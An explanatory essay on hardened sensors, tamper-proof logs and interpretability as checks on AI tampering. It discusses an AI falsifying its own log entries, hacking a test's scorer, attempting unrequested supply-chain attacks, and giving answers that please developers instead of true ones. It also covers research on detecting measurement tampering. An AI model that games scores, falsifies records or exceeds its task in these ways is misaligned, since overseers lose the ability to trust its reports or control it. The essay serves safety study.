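If the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year. An AI that can now complete a one-day task could, after three years, complete one that takes a person 512 working days. The real pace may be slower or faster, but a sensor's casing may have to last much longer than three years, and its rating reflects only how it performed when it was tested.

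A sensor that accepts software updates could also be open to a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker compromises software that the victim later installs. A capable AI might attempt one even if nobody asked it to.

An AI's skill with software mainly helps it prepare an attack, for example by searching a copy of the sensor's software for flaws, as Campana and Bédrune did with a hardware security module in 2019. It doesn't show how quickly the AI could open a sealed housing. A cautious designer would therefore expect little delay from software that is hard to understand, and more from the need to drill, scrape and solder, unless the AI controls robots. The most useful experiment would give identical sensors to two teams of testers, let only one team use an AI, and compare how long each team takes to find an attack and how long it takes to repeat it.

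### Oversight that has no sensor to harden

Developers today oversee AI mostly by reading logs of what it did, looking at its test scores, and asking people to judge its answers. They can check whether a program passes its tests, but the program's safety isn't a physical object, like a diamond, that they could attach a chip to.

Cryptography still helps with the records. A hash chain can show that nobody edited a log after it was written, but if the AI writes its own entries, the chain will also preserve any false ones. It is better for a separate computer, outside the AI's control, to record the commands that the AI runs. A signed test score shows which program produced the score, but the AI may have scored well without doing what the test was meant to measure. A signed human judgement shows who approved an answer, but not whether that person understood it.

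The scoring also needs protection. During a test of its hacking abilities, an AI might break into other computers to learn how the scorer works, and the signature on the resulting score would still be valid.

A deeper difficulty is that an AI trained to report whether the diamond is "safe" might instead learn "shmafe", a word that a participant in the Alignment Research Center thread invented to mean safe from every attack that humans can understand or detect. Both words get the same label in every example that people can label correctly, so the labels cannot teach the AI which one people mean. The participant thought that sensors could resolve this ambiguity for facts they can measure, but not for concepts such as justice.

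Friedl and colleagues proved a formal version of this in June 2026. Their paper distinguishes facts that the developers can observe from latent ones, which they cannot. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports don't include sunshine, so the developers can't reward the AI directly for being right about it. An honest AI gives its own best estimate, while another might give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' judgements are always correct during training, both AIs receive the maximum reward. The theorem states that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce the honest AI, even if the feedback is perfect.

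A hardened sensor can turn a latent fact into an observable one. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. Similarly, a light sensor would let the developers reward correct answers about sunshine. But because the theorem already allows for perfect feedback, better sensors during training cannot guarantee that the AI will be honest about anything the sensors don't measure.

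Such training may often work, since the theorem only rules out a guarantee that it will. Sensors that stay in place after training can still be useful, because an owner with a reliable scale under the diamond can check the weight without asking the AI.

### Looking for tampering inside the model

The theorem doesn't cover methods that examine an AI's internal computation. ARC held a similar view when it set up the contest, and suspected that better data alone would not be enough.

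Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early attempt to detect tampering this way. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built four collections of text examples, one of which represents a diamond vault as short computer programs. Each example comes with several measurements meant to show whether something happened, such as the diamond staying in place. In some examples, the measurements are all positive only because something interfered with them. The task is to separate those cases from the genuine ones, given a language model that predicts the measurements well. The researchers' techniques did better than simple baselines on most of the collections but left much room for improvement.

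The study tested detectors on tampering that the researchers had written into the examples. It did not test whether an AI would tamper or could get past a real casing. Friedl and colleagues list later work on methods that predict a language model's beliefs from its internal activity, and on AI systems designed to be honest from the start. They also warn that an AI may not have beliefs in a form people can interpret. Nobody has shown that any of these methods works reliably on an AI more capable than its overseers.

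There is no publicly documented case of an AI tampering with a hardened physical sensor. This is weak evidence that the sensors would resist tampering, because few AI systems have had both the physical means and a reason to attack one.
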